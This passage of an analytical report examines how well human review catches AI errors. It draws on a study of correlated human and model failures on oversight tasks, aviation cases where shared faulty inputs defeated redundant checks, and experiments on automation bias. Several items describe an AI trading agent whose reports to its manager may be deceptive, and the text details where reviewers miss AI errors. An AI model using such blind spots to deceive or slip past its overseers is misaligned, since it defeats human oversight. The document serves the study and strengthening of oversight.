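The most direct evidence on joint failure comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026). Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, all resembling the work of overseeing AI. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions. They worked alone in one condition and had help from a model in the other two. For each item, Shi and colleagues took the most common of the three answers as the committee's answer.

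Working alone, the committees scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, only the committee was right, and on 15.5%, only Sonnet was. Both were wrong on 22.0%. If they had failed independently, both would have been wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0%. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore about 1.7, and at these failure rates it could not have exceeded 2.7.

On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 means failing on exactly the same items. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 0.60. The two models shared more errors than a model and the human committee did, which is consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). A human check added more than a second model would have, but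 far less than it would have if human and model errors were independent.

The overall ratio hides large differences between tasks. The table covers the six largest datasets in the test set. Its last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report.

| Task | Committee misses, all items | Committee misses, items Sonnet got wrong | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
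| Factual questions that need a search | 20% | 47% | 2.4 |
| Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 15% | 54% | 3.5 |
| Cultural knowledge | 29% | 60% | 2.1 |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 54% | 64% | 1.2 |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 53% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 60% | 78% | 1.3 |

The household-robot tasks have the highest ratio, but people caught nearly half of Sonnet's errors there. They caught fewer than a quarter on the reasoning puzzles, where the ratio is low, because they found the puzzles hard whether or not Sonnet had failed. The middle column of figures is therefore the relevant one for estimating escapes. Differences in average difficulty between the eight datasets account for about a fifth of the excess joint failures. The rest comes from people and Sonnet failing on the same items within a dataset.

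Several features of the study limit how far these numbers apply elsewhere. The raters were crowd workers, so a radiologist or an experienced programmer might share fewer errors with a model, or different ones. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the items are much harder for AI than most everyday work. A system that errs on 2% of cases could have a very different ratio. Some shared errors may also come from the answer key. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of reference answers to be correct, and where a reference answer is wrong, sensible answers from both a person and a model can be counted as errors. It is also unknown whether raters looked things up online. If some of those working alone consulted a chatbot, their errors would have looked more like a model's.

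### Errors that people are well placed to catch

Shi and colleagues also examined the items on which people and models disagreed. People were particularly good at recognising ordinary physical danger. Among household tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People were also sometimes too cautious. They refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted.

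People were also good at correcting false accusations. Some items showed an AI trading agent reporting to its manager after receiving insider tips. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet labelled deceptive, and Sonnet correctly judged only two that people labelled deceptive. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. A reviewer who is good at clearing false alarms may therefore add little protection against deception.

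On cultural questions, raters and models marked each proposed answer as true or false, and usually only one was true. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked just one, it was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. The form of a model's answer can therefore suggest when a human check is worth most, although this depends on how the test was built.

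Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question to which 67% of people correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o, an older model, often answered "torch". A reviewer's everyday knowledge is most useful for catching errors like these.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who makes the best checker. The committees were less accurate than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On all eight, they also correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong.

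### When raters had a model's help

In one assisted condition, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short justification but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. Neither changed overall accuracy much. Committees scored 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with delegated subtasks.

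Average accuracy barely changed, but errors shifted toward the items that the models got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegated subtasks. Gains of 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right and 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right largely offset these losses. The ratios in the table are again simple arithmetic.

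| Condition | Committee misses, all items | Committee misses, items the model got wrong | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 37.5% | 63.3% | 1.7 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 38.3% | 79.4% | 2.1 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 37.5% | 63.8% | 1.7 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 35.5% | 78.2% | 2.2 |

With delegated subtasks, reviewers' overall accuracy rose slightly, but they caught only 22% of Gemini's errors instead of 36%. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this decline.

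In one of the insider-trading reports, for example, the agent's message to its manager disclosed the tips, and the reference answer was "not deceptive". All three raters working alone gave that answer. Sonnet's candidate answers included both verdicts, and all three raters who saw them chose "deceptive", with less confidence on average than the unassisted raters had reported. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the one about users' preferences. Anchoring is one possible reason. Delegating subtasks left raters little to do on some tasks. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

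The comparison between conditions is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, with different people in each condition for any given dataset, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the factual and cultural questions, the models whose errors they counted could search the web, but the models that gave the help could not, so the raters did not always see the answer that Shi and colleagues later compared with theirs. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but there was a drop with both kinds of help. Individual raters were also less accurate with help. On items the model got wrong, their accuracy was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks, averaged equally across the eight datasets.

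## Shared faulty inputs: pilots, instruments and cockpit automation

A reviewer whose strengths and weaknesses are nothing like the AI's will still repeat its mistake if both work from the same wrong figure. Suppose two checks go wrong independently, with probabilities p1 and p2, when their shared input is correct. Let c be the probability that the input is wrong, and assume that a wrong input always defeats both checks. Then

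joint failure = c + (1 − c) × p1 × p2

If the input is wrong once in a thousand cases (c = 0.001) and each check otherwise fails once in a hundred (p1 = p2 = 0.01), joint failure is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the 0.0001 an analyst would calculate by ignoring the bad input. About ten in eleven joint failures come from the bad input, although it is a tenth as common as an ordinary lapse by either check. The problem would be hard to see in the individual failure rates, because the bad input raises each of them only from 1% to 1.1%.

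Making both checks ten times more reliable would reduce joint failure only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, and adding a third check of the same input would do no better. Halving the rate of bad inputs would reduce it to 0.0006, and a comparison with a separate source that caught nine in ten bad inputs would reduce it to 0.0002.

The formula is too pessimistic when the wrong value is absurd, because someone will probably notice it, so c should count only the bad inputs that both checks would accept. The dangerous inputs are wrong but plausible. Aviation has well-documented examples of these because investigators can often reconstruct what each instrument showed and what each pilot compared it with.

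### What each cockpit check depends on

Airliners normally have two pilots, one flying and one monitoring, and each has separate instruments. An Airbus A320 has three altimeter systems (one for each pilot and a standby), which calculate altitude from the outside air pressure. Since air pressure also changes with the weather, the pilots must enter the local pressure, adjusted to sea level. They get this setting from an air traffic controller or a recorded airport broadcast. If they enter too high a value, the altimeters show the aircraft higher than it is.

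The table lists the main checks on an approach to landing. It draws on *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), a report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

| Check | What it can reveal | Can it reveal a wrong pressure setting shared by both pilots? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring pilot repeats the controller's figure | A figure misheard in the cockpit | Only if the controller notices the slip |
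| Alert when the two pilots' altimeters or settings differ | A faulty instrument, or a setting that one pilot mistyped | No |
| Altitude compared with distance from the runway | A departure from the planned descent | No |
| Radio altimeter, with automatic spoken callouts | Height above the ground, measured by a radar echo | Yes |
| Ground-proximity warning system | A descent too close to the ground | Yes, if the aircraft enters the alert zone |
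| View of the runway and its lights | An approach that is too high or too low | Yes, but not in cloud |

Two pilots and three altimeter systems protect well against a broken instrument or one person's slip, but not against a wrong setting that the pilots enter in all three systems.

### A wrong pressure setting at Paris

On 23 May 2022, an A320 with 178 people on board descended through cloud and heavy rain towards Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. The radio system that usually guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew flew an approach that used the altimeters for vertical guidance. A controller gave them an altimeter setting of 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. With that setting, the aircraft flew the whole descent about 280 feet (85 metres) too low.

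The co-pilot correctly repeated the wrong number, and the controller did not notice her own error. The two pilots' altimeters agreed. The flight computer used the altimeter reading both to build the descent path and to measure how far the aircraft was from it, so the deviation indicator stayed centred. The captain told investigators that the co-pilot had compared altitude with distance every nautical mile and found the aircraft on the correct path each time. All of these checks worked as intended, but none could have detected the error.

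Before descending, both pilots had written down the correct value, 1001, from the airport broadcast. Neither the airline nor Airbus required them to compare it with the controller's figure, and the captain said he tended to trust controllers because their information was more recent. Another crew who received the same wrong value read back the correct one, but the controller missed that clue too.

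The checks that did not depend on the setting also failed, for other reasons. The pilots remembered hearing the radio altimeter's callouts only at 2,500 and 1,000 feet, though the equipment produced every programmed callout when investigators tested it later. The ground-proximity system gave no warning because its 1998 software suppressed warnings close to the runway. An alarm sounded in the control tower, but the controller took nine seconds to radio the crew, who did not hear him. The pilots began to climb only because they had reached the altitude at which they had to abandon the approach if they couldn't see the runway. At its lowest point, the aircraft was 6 feet above the ground and more than 1.5 kilometres from the runway.

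On the second attempt, the crew still had the wrong setting. The controller gave the right figure this time, but the co-pilot repeated the old one and the controller missed the difference. The pilots landed safely because they came out of the cloud in time to see the ground and correct their path.

BEA describes an almost identical error at Abu Dhabi in 2020, when the crew of an Etihad Boeing 787 used an altimeter setting 10 hectopascals too high and flew about 280 feet too low. They noticed that the runway's approach-slope lights were all red, meaning the aircraft was too low, and abandoned the approach at about 210 feet above the ground. The lights revealed the error because their colour depends only on the pilots' viewing angle.

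France's civil aviation safety directorate found 146 reports of wrong altimeter pressure settings on approach in its database for 2020 to 2022. In 38% of them, nobody noticed the error during the flight. In 36%, the setting was wrong by exactly 10 hectopascals, a one-digit error that gives a believable value. Most reports came from approaches that used radio guidance, where a wrong setting doesn't shift the descent path. The true number of errors is unknown, because only one French airline searched its flight data for them systematically.

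After the Paris incident, BEA advised pilots to check the setting against another source. Some airlines already required this, but crews can still skip the check. In 2021, a crew flying for the French airline Hop! did so on the way into Nantes and flew about 530 feet too low. Air traffic services in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use a ground system that automatically compares the setting an aircraft transmits with the local pressure, so the check doesn't depend on a busy pilot remembering it.

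### When a second opinion repeats the fault

On 2 October 1996, a Boeing 757 operated by Aeroperú left Lima at night with masking tape over the three static ports on its left side. These openings supply outside air pressure to the altimeters, airspeed indicators and air-data computers, according to a news report on the accident by Lopez. Maintenance staff had covered the ports to protect them while cleaning the aircraft and forgot to remove the tape. The pilots did not spot it during their pre-flight checks. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin called the blockage a "common failure mode" of the two main air-data systems and the backup, which were supposed to be independent.

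Unlike the Paris crew, these pilots soon realised that something was wrong with their instruments. They asked the controller in Lima, who told them that they were at 4,000 feet, which matched their altimeter. According to *"It must be fictitious!" Aeroperu 603*, an account on the aviation safety blog Fear of Landing, the controller was reading an altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, so his confirmation repeated the same false reading.

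The pilots needed a measurement that did not depend on the blocked ports, and the controller could not provide one. He would still have met any organisational test of independence, because he had a different employer, building and screen.

*B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official investigation, reports that the aircraft's stall and ground-proximity warnings worked correctly, but the crew did not respond to them or use the radio altimeter. By then, some of their instruments were giving false readings that contradicted the true readings from others. The cockpit recording includes the words "it's fictitious" and, from the co-pilot as the stall warning sounded, "how can we not be stalling?" The aircraft hit the sea and all 70 people on board died. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* gives the captain's final readings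 as 9,500 feet and 450 knots, though the aircraft struck the water at 260 knots.

An independent source could therefore help the pilots only if they worked out, in the dark and with alarms sounding, which of their instruments depended on the blocked ports.

### Numbers entered once and copied

A shared faulty input can also come from a typing error. On 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 at Melbourne used a laptop to calculate their take-off speeds and engine settings. The first officer meant to enter a weight of 362.9 tonnes but typed 262.9. He then copied the weight and the results onto the flight plan. The captain entered the laptop's results into the aircraft's computer, and the two pilots compared them with the figures on the flight plan. The figures matched because both sets came from the same calculation.

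The aircraft was therefore too slow to lift off when the first officer raised its nose. The tail hit the runway, and the aircraft ran off the end and struck a light and several antennae before it climbed away. It later landed safely with all 275 people on board. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) describes how several checks missed the error.

Some of those checks did use an independent source. The aircraft's computer had the correct weight of 361.9 tonnes, which excluded a one-tonne allowance for last-minute changes. The pilots were supposed to compare this with the weight in the laptop, but they missed that step, probably because of distractions in the cockpit. Later, the first officer read the correct weight from the computer and then the wrong one from the flight plan. He assumed he had made a copying error and changed the flight plan to 362.9 tonnes.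 This removed the evidence of the error but left the wrong speeds and engine settings in place.

The last check was to compare two calculations of a speed that depends mainly on weight, one from the laptop and one from the aircraft's computer. They should have been within 2 knots of each other, but the laptop gave 225 knots and the aircraft's computer gave 265. The captain accepted the figure. The ATSB suggested that he may have missed the difference because both numbers ended in 5. People can miss errors even when they have an independent source to compare against, and these pilots had at least three chances to make such a comparison.

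The crew's experience did not make the weight look wrong either. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that they flew different types of aircraft and had seen take-off weights between 150 and 370 tonnes in the previous two months. Australian and French studies found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had occurred at least once a year, and that crews typically noticed the errors very late or not at all. ATSB's *Data entry error and tailstrike involving Boeing 737-838* reports that, after a similar event at Sydney in 2014, Qantas added a check that the weight in the flight computer matches the final load sheet.

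Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing flight from Auckland to Antarctica, crashed into Mount Erebus on 28 November 1979 after staff changed its route without telling the crew. The airline had briefed the crew on a route down the middle of McMurdo Sound. A typing error had earlier put one of the route's coordinates two degrees of longitude away from its intended position. Staff corrected the error just before the flight, which moved the route over Mount Erebus. The navigation computer and that day's flight plan shared the new coordinates, so comparing them would not have revealed the change. Only a comparison with the earlier briefing could have revealed it. A whiteout hid the slope ahead, and everyone on board died.

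Accounts differ on how far the change explains the crash. The Royal Commission (1981) concluded that the dominant cause was the airline's act of "changing the computer track of the aircraft without telling the aircrew", as quoted in a newspaper report of the time, *DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline*. The chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, had found no evidence that the error misled the crew. erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report* describes this disagreement as central to the argument about what caused the crash.

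A radio beacon at McMurdo Base had exposed the original typing error two weeks earlier, because the beacon's position did not come from the airline's data. According to *Navigation error reported shortly before Erebus crash*, a 1980 newspaper report on the inquiry, another Air New Zealand captain noticed that the navigation computer seemed to have the base in the wrong place. He flew over the beacon and tried to update the computer.

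### One false satellite signal, many systems

Interference with satellite navigation can feed one false input to many aircraft systems at once. Jamming blocks the signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones. A researcher who tracks the problem estimates that interference affects around 900 flights a day, many of them near conflict zones (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). Crews have seen their position jump by miles on the map and have heard warnings to pull up while flying at a safe altitude.

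The aircraft's receiver accepts the false position and passes it on to other systems, including some meant to catch errors. IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes that automated monitoring and warning systems also rely on satellite navigation. Motion sensors on board can track an aircraft's position without an outside signal, so they could serve as an independent check. But many aircraft combine the sensors' data with satellite data, and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, warned in January 2026 that false satellite data can override more robust sensors.

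Pilots can't always isolate the fault. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, written by an industry working group in 2024, advises pilots to disconnect satellite positions from the flight computer, but cautions that this does not protect the ground-proximity system or the weather radar. According to IFALPA (2025), some effects last after the false signal has gone, possibly into the next flight. The abstract of IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation* (2026) adds that interference has affected some systems that nobody had recognised as dependent on satellite navigation. If a certified aircraft can have unrecognised dependencies, an organisation should not assume that it knows every dependency in an office workflow.

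Spoofing is also harder to notice than jamming, because a jammed receiver usually fails in an obvious way while a spoofed one continues to show a believable position. The European Union's aviation safety agency says in its bulletin on interference, updated in July, that crews have no specific alert to tell them which kind they are facing, and it considers spoofing the greater safety risk (EASA, 2026).

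The Paris incident shows why engineers cannot simply remove satellite data from warning systems. Honeywell, which made the aircraft's ground-proximity system, estimated that a later version using satellite positions would have warned the crew about 15 seconds before the aircraft reached its lowest point. Whether a check is independent depends on which input is wrong, so a system that uses satellite positions may be a good check on a wrong pressure setting but a poor one on a false satellite signal.

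False alarms also affect how pilots treat true ones. An airline pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to switch off terrain alarms, and the president of the pilots' federation feared that pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems. Pilots can still use ground-based transmitters and other tools that do not need satellites, but a crew that has switched off the terrain alarm has one fewer check if the aircraft flies too low.

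### One document, two readers

Someone who checks an AI's answer against the document the AI used is in much the same position as the Paris co-pilot comparing altitude with distance. The checker can find that the AI misread the document, but not that the document is wrong.

Suppose a shop uses an AI to draft replies to customers from its returns policy. The policy on file allows returns for 60 days, but the shop has since shortened the period to 30. The AI tells a customer they have 60 days and cites the policy. A careful reviewer opens the policy, finds the 60-day limit and approves the reply. A reviewer who answered from the same file without seeing the draft would also have said 60 days, so automation bias did not cause the error.

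In the earlier drafting example, 20 wrong drafts in 10,000 got through if the AI's and the reviewer's failures were independent. Suppose that figure holds when the source documents are correct, but 0.5% of drafts rely on a document that is wrong in a way neither the AI nor the reviewer would notice. By the formula, about 70 wrong drafts in 10,000 then get through. Training the reviewer to miss 5% of the AI's own errors instead of 10% would reduce that only to about 60.

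The usual tests would not reveal the extra 50. If an examiner plants errors in the drafts and leaves the source documents alone, the reviewer will still catch nine in ten. A test that scores the AI on whether its answers match its sources would count the reply about 60 days as correct. To estimate c, the organisation has to check a sample of its documents against an outside source, such as the manager who sets the returns policy. The sample may need to be large, because if one draft in 200 relies on a faulty document, a sample of 200 drafts will contain one such case on average and may well contain none.

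Datasets and specifications create the same problem. If a sales database counts some orders twice, an AI's forecast and an analyst's check of last year's total will both include the duplicates. If a software specification gives last year's tax rate, an AI can write code that follows it, a programmer can confirm that the code matches, and tests written from the same specification will pass. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs also came from one specification. If it had contained a wrong requirement, all 27 programs and a reference program written from the same text could have agreed on the wrong result.

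More reviewers or a better AI would not fix a wrong document unless one of them had information that contradicted it. The practical step is to find out where the information for each check comes from and to give at least one person a different source for the most important facts. For example, a nurse can weigh the patient instead of rereading the record, and a payroll clerk can look up the current tax rate on the government's website.

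Finding a mismatch is only useful if someone then traces its cause. The first officer at Melbourne had the right weight in one place and the wrong weight in another, and he corrected the paperwork instead of the calculation. A reviewer who finds that the AI's figure differs from an outside source could make the same mistake by correcting the draft but leaving the faulty document in use, where it will cause the same error again.

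People can also corrupt a shared source deliberately, and the past rate of accidental errors is then a poor guide to c. The reviewer is even worse off if the AI chooses which parts of the source the reviewer sees, because excerpts from a correct document may still mislead.

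## How seeing the AI's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who has accurate documents and could have answered the question alone may still repeat the AI's error after seeing its answer. For example, if an AI system suggests asthma for a breathless patient who actually has a blood clot in the lung, the doctor may also diagnose asthma.

### How a first answer leads to a shared error

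Without the AI's suggestion of asthma, the doctor might have listed several possible causes and compared them. After seeing it, she starts from asthma and asks whether anything rules it out, which is an example of anchoring.

Because she starts from asthma, she asks about wheezing and allergies, which are common, but not about a recent long flight or a swollen calf. Answers that fit asthma seem to confirm it, even if they would fit a clot equally well. After a few such answers the matter looks settled, so she stops asking sooner than she would have if she hadn't been shown a diagnosis.

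If she still has a doubt, acting on it is more work than ignoring it. She can accept the suggestion with one click, but to reject it she has to find a better diagnosis, record her reasons and perhaps explain later why she overruled a system that is usually right.

These steps are hard to observe. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that much of the research uses a judge-advisor design, in which one person receives advice and decides what to do with it. The final decision can show that the advice mattered, but not whether the person searched less or had a doubt they didn't mention.

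### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A lawyer who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a contract clause makes an error of commission. If the AI highlights risky clauses and she skims past an unmarked one that she would otherwise have questioned, she makes an error of omission. An explanation from the AI might help her with the misread clause, but the AI gives no explanation for a clause it never mentions.

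Both errors appeared in early laboratory simulations of flight monitoring. Participants knew that the automated aid was fallible and that their other instruments were completely reliable, yet many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Researchers often attribute such results to complacency. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues object that this explanation, like the term "over-reliance", combines several mechanisms, some of which don't involve trusting the tool.

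A tool that produces many false alarms takes up the reviewer's time, so she may miss a problem because the tool distracted her, not because she believed it. False alarms can also teach her to dismiss correct alarms. The tool can also change her threshold for acting. She might once have questioned any borderline clause, but now waits to see whether the tool marks it. People may also rely on a tool they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have nothing better, or feel less responsible because something else is also checking.

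These mechanisms need different remedies. Telling reviewers to be vigilant doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. Alberdi and colleagues note that even a sensible rule, such as making reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output, could fail if the main problem is a changed threshold, and could make matters worse by adding to time pressure. Their account draws on their own research on mammography and on earlier studies. It doesn't establish how much each mechanism matters in a given workplace, so an organisation would have to investigate that for itself.

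### When following the AI is reasonable

Alberdi and colleagues also describe "normative reliance", which means relying on a tool because experience has correctly taught the user that it is usually right. This is a serious problem for treating human review as a safety layer, because even a sensible reviewer may remove very few errors.

In the earlier drafting example, 200 of 10,000 drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 180 of them. Suppose she also objects to 5% of the 9,800 correct drafts. She then makes 180 justified objections and 490 unjustified ones, so 73% of the drafts she judges wrong are correct. If she only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, she should approve everything. That would leave 200 mistakes, compared with 510 if she acted on her own judgement (20 missed errors and 490 needless objections), but her review would no longer remove any errors.

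The right policy depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In this example, her objections are worthwhile on average if an escape is more than 490/180, or about 2.7, times as bad as a needless objection. An escape easily meets that threshold if it could injure someone and an objection takes two minutes. But the reviewer may have to bear the burden of every objection herself, while an escape harms somebody else.

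The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI erred on only 0.2% of drafts, the same reviewer would make 18 justified objections and 499 unjustified ones, and a missed error would have to do about 28 times as much harm as a needless objection for objecting to be worthwhile. Training that treats deference as a character flaw will probably not work on a reviewer who has noticed these odds.

### Measuring the AI's influence

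To measure the AI's influence, an organisation should take the items the AI got wrong and compare the same reviewers' error rates on them with and without the AI's answers. The items must match because people do worse than usual on questions that a model gets wrong, even without seeing its answers, as the comparison of people and language models on safety tasks showed. Since nobody can judge the same item afresh twice, researchers usually assign people or items to the two conditions at random.

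Other comparisons are easier to make but can mislead. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial compares physicians given erroneous advice with physicians given error-free advice, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The gap between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, so it can be large even if physicians given wrong advice do no worse than they would alone.

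*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing participants a model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The sample was small (122 questions). The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance, but these results give no evidence that the help made people worse at catching the model's errors. Shi and colleagues did find a drop with candidate answers.

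### Reasoning problems with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. It used seven problems whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On randomly chosen problems, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the obvious but wrong answer with a short, confident explanation. The last row of the table assumes that exactly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

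| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI available | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where the AI was right | 45.8% | 71.0% | +25.2 |
| Problems where the AI was wrong | 45.8% | 31.5% | −14.3 |
| All problems | 45.8% | about 51% | about +5 |

Overall accuracy rose even though half of the advice was wrong. But on the problems the AI got wrong, where a safety layer would have mattered, people's error rate rose from 54.2% to 68.5%. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had responded in the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 67%, with no improvement on the problems the AI got wrong.

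Shaw and Nave chose at random which problems the chatbot would answer wrongly, so those problems were no harder on average than the others. The 14.3-point loss therefore measures the effect of having the chatbot, not of problems that are hard for both people and AI. The loss is an average over everyone who had access, and participants opened the chat on only about half of the problems. When they opened it and got a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it.

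Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. An organisation that sends only low-confidence decisions for a second review could therefore miss many of the errors the AI introduced.

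People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, did better when the chatbot was wrong.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Across all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points when people worked without AI and by 11.3 points when the AI was wrong. The drop was no larger when the AI was wrong, so there is no sign that time pressure made people more easily misled by it. An organisation that gave its reviewers more time could expect them to catch more errors, even if the AI influenced them just as much.

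In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Those in this group who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback together reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. However, accuracy rose more on the one problem each person solved without AI (from 42.4% to 64.2%) than on problems where the AI was wrong (from 30.7% to 45.5%).

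Reviewers with rewards and feedback would therefore let fewer errors through. But they did not lose less from having a wrong AI. The loss was 11.7 points without rewards and feedback and 18.7 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A wrong chatbot still removed much of the improvement from rewards and feedback.

The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without payment. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time.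 Without feedback, participants had little chance of noticing a bad adviser, and the model's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded them (48% for the model that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right).

These participants recorded their own answers before the model argued with them, so the model can sway people even when they answer first. However, the study compared people's later answers with their first ones and had no group that reconsidered without advice. The questions were also exceptionally hard. Students in a preliminary test averaged 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

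Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer, and that participants trusted language models more than human advisers. A common explanation is that fluent, assured language conveys unwarranted confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The greater persuasiveness of conversations fits this explanation, but a conversation also gives the model more chances to answer objections.

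### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Medical expertise helps, but wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which such advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. In experiments with radiologists, experience also reduced the influence of wrong advice without removing it, although *AISIM*, a study of an AI tool for medical images, found no significant difference between experience levels. In that study, the odds of a participant matching the AI's wrong suggestions were 3.8 times higher with the tool than without it.

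A randomised simulation published in September applied the paired comparison to a current type of product, an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses as it goes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. In some consultations, the doctor saw the assistant's suggestions. In the others, the assistant ran in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

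Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions, compared with 62.3% when the suggestions were hidden. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestions in 55.8% of consultations if they were visible and 38.8% if they were hidden. About two thirds of the agreement in the visible condition would therefore probably have occurred anyway, so treating the full 55.8% as automation bias would overstate the effect.

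Doctors who could not see the assistant's answer may have agreed with it partly because both relied on the same conversation. The assistant heard only what the doctor and patient said, so if the doctor never asked the crucial question, the assistant lacked the answer too. The remaining 17-point difference is consistent with visible suggestions influencing the doctors, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in agreement to a large increase. The assistant made these errors itself, which is more realistic than planting them but left fewer consultations to compare. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

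Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, so any errors it caused did not come from making doctors hurry. However, the doctors may have spent the extra time reading its suggestions rather than questioning the patient.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, including a check on whether physicians had absorbed the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is less informative about what happens when the chatbot is wrong, because a few harmful changes could go undetected among the many notes on which physicians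 and chatbot would have agreed anyway.

### Law students who caught most mistakes

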